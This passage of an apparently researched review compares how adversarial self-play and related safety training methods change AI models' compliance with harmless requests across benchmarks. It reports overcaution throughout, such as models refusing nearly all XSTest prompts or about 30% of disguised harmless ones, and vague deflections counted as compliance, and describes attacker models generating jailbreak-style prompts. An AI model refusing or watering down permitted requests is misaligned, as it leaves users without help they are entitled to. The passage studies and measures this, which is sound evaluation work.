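| Liu and colleagues | 87.2 → 89.0 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 96.0 → 93.2 | 91.2 → 88.8 | 98.4 → 96.8 |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | – | 82.4 → 82.8 | – |

XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the three results at 7B amount to a gain of three prompts, a loss of six and a gain of one. Any of these could be due to chance. But Liu and colleagues found a rise at all three model sizes and La Malfa and colleagues found a fall at all three, which suggests a systematic difference in how they ran the test.

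The untrained models' scores support the same conclusion. Before any self-play, the 3B model scored 87.2% in one paper and 96.0% in the other. This difference is larger than any change from training.

The prompts are unlikely to be the cause, since both teams used XSTest through the same evaluation software from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Paulus and colleagues replaced the software's usual judge with GPT-4o, which probably explains why they got lower scores throughout. The judge is a less likely explanation for the other two teams, who appear to have kept the usual one.

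The remaining possible cause is the way the models produced their answers. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together, removed the reasoning, and passed the first 512 tokens of the answer to the judge. La Malfa and colleagues report using Ai2's own prompts and settings. If those settings left out the reasoning instructions or cut responses short, the Self-RedTeam defender was answering in a format it had not been trained to use. This seems the most likely cause, but neither paper tests it.

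La Malfa and colleagues attribute the falls in compliance to shared weights, arguing that conflicting gradients make the defender refuse too broadly. Their results give this little support. Their method, ABS, separates the roles, yet its XSTest compliance fell from 91.2% to 88.4% at 7B and from 98.4% to 96.8% at 14B, about as much as with Self-RedTeam. ABS had a clearly smaller fall only at 3B.

A second table in their paper lists 91.5% for the 7B ABS model, and the text cites this as an improvement on the original. That figure is probably a copying error, because no whole number of prompts out of 250 gives 91.5% and the same model scores 91.5% on XSTest's harmful prompts.

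The same team found almost no change on WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, where compliance stayed above 99% for every Self-RedTeam model. Liu and colleagues found small losses on these prompts and small gains on XSTest. The evidence from Qwen therefore suggests only that Self-RedTeam changes benign compliance by a few points at most.

### Deflection and the strength of the attacker

AdvGame trains for usefulness more directly, because its judge favours fuller answers to harmless requests and favours deflections over flat refusals. The next table gives benign compliance and two measures of general usefulness, all in per cent. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a language model to compare answers, but Arena-Hard has harder requests.

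| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | XSTest | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 100.0 | 82.4 | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 98.4 | 82.8 | 28.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 94.4 | 81.2 | 27.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 98.8 | 84.4 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 72.8 | 75.6 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 69.9 | 88.0 | 32.8 | 41.0 |

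AdvGame kept general usefulness largely intact without a separate set of ordinary examples, and it raised the Arena-Hard score of both models. Usefulness did not depend on the attacker learning. With a frozen attacker, Qwen's Arena-Hard score was 61.8%, about the same as before, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts roughly doubled, from 8.5% to 16.6%.

Over-refusal was most serious on Llama, which refused about 30% of harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks after AdvGame training. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker. Such prompts are hard to write, and they think the Llama attacker produced too narrow a range of them. They left ready-made prompts of this kind out of the training data to study the game by itself, but note that developers could add them.

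Paulus and colleagues also cite Self-RedTeam's similar result on Llama, 72.8%, but the original paper reported 93.6%. They trained the Self-RedTeam model they tested themselves. Its scores on MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks are close to those of the abliterated Llama, so they may have started from that model, for which Liu and colleagues reported 80.6%.

Other results fit the idea that the attacker's skill matters. A stronger attacker led to fewer wrongful refusals in MAGIC, where the attacker also rewrites harmless seed prompts, but to more in AdvGRPO, where it does not. Strengthening AdvGRPO's attacker further trains the defender to refuse disguised prompts without training it to recognise harmless ones.

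Deflection reduces the harm done when the defender wrongly suspects a user. In one exchange from Paulus and colleagues' paper, the attacker asked for anonymised medical records from a stop-smoking campaign, supposedly for research. The defender declined to supply them but explained how to approach the health authority and get ethics approval, which could have helped a genuine researcher.

Deflection doesn't help someone who asked an ordinary question. In the chocolate cake example from the instructions for AdvGame's judge, a full recipe scores 0 for deflection, while a vague outline that mentions the oven temperature scores about 6. A defender that treated a harmless request as harmful could give a similarly vague answer, and a test that measures only refusals would count it as compliance.

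### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

The effect of latent adversarial training and CircuitBreaker on responses to harmless requests depends heavily on the model and the test. The table gives benign compliance and AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

| Tested by | Starting model | Defence | WildJailbreak | XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Latent adversarial training | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
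| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | CircuitBreaker | 89.2 | 93.6 | 25.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 90.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Latent adversarial training | 88.4 | 55.2 | 32.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | CircuitBreaker | 99.6 | 95.2 | 35.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 97.6 | 96.4 | 35.8 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 68.0 | 62.0 | 25.5 |
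| Paulus and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | CircuitBreaker | 48.4 | 82.4 | 28.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that latent adversarial training cut Llama's compliance on XSTest from 92.4% to 0.4%, or one answered prompt out of 250. Paulus and colleagues measured 62.0% compliance in a publicly released version based on the slightly older Llama 3. The method therefore seems to cause substantial over-refusal, but the near-total collapse may be specific to the model Liu and colleagues tested.

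CircuitBreaker is a stronger competitor on Llama, where it nearly matched Self-RedTeam's compliance on both tests and had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval. But Paulus and colleagues found that it answered fewer than half of the disguised harmless prompts. The two teams used different starting models and judges, so neither result is enough to determine how cautious CircuitBreaker makes a model.

Training against an evolving attacker does not by itself prevent over-refusal. LifelongSA alternates between training an attacker and a defender, and its Llama 3 defender answered only 11.2% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and 59.2% of those in XSTest. The same defender scored 4.4% on Arena-Hard.

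### What XSTest and OR-Bench leave out

XSTest mostly tests whether a model overreacts to particular words, and it contains no harmless requests built like jailbreaks. The ordinary Llama model trained without private reasoning answered 98.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's. Llama with latent adversarial training answered only 0.4% on XSTest but 82.4% on WildJailbreak. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have missed severe over-refusal.

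OR-Bench has far more harmless prompts than XSTest, but the self-play results on it are of little use for measuring over-refusal. Liu and colleagues used only its toxic prompts, and Wang and colleagues reported no figure from before training for comparison.

Both benchmarks use single requests, so they don't show whether a defender becomes suspicious during a long, innocent conversation, or whether an agent abandons a legitimate task because a web page contains an odd sentence. They also count refusals without grading the answers, so a reply that is too short or vague to use can still pass. Because researchers chose the prompts to provoke refusals, a 5% refusal rate on either benchmark does not mean a deployed model would refuse 5% of ordinary requests.
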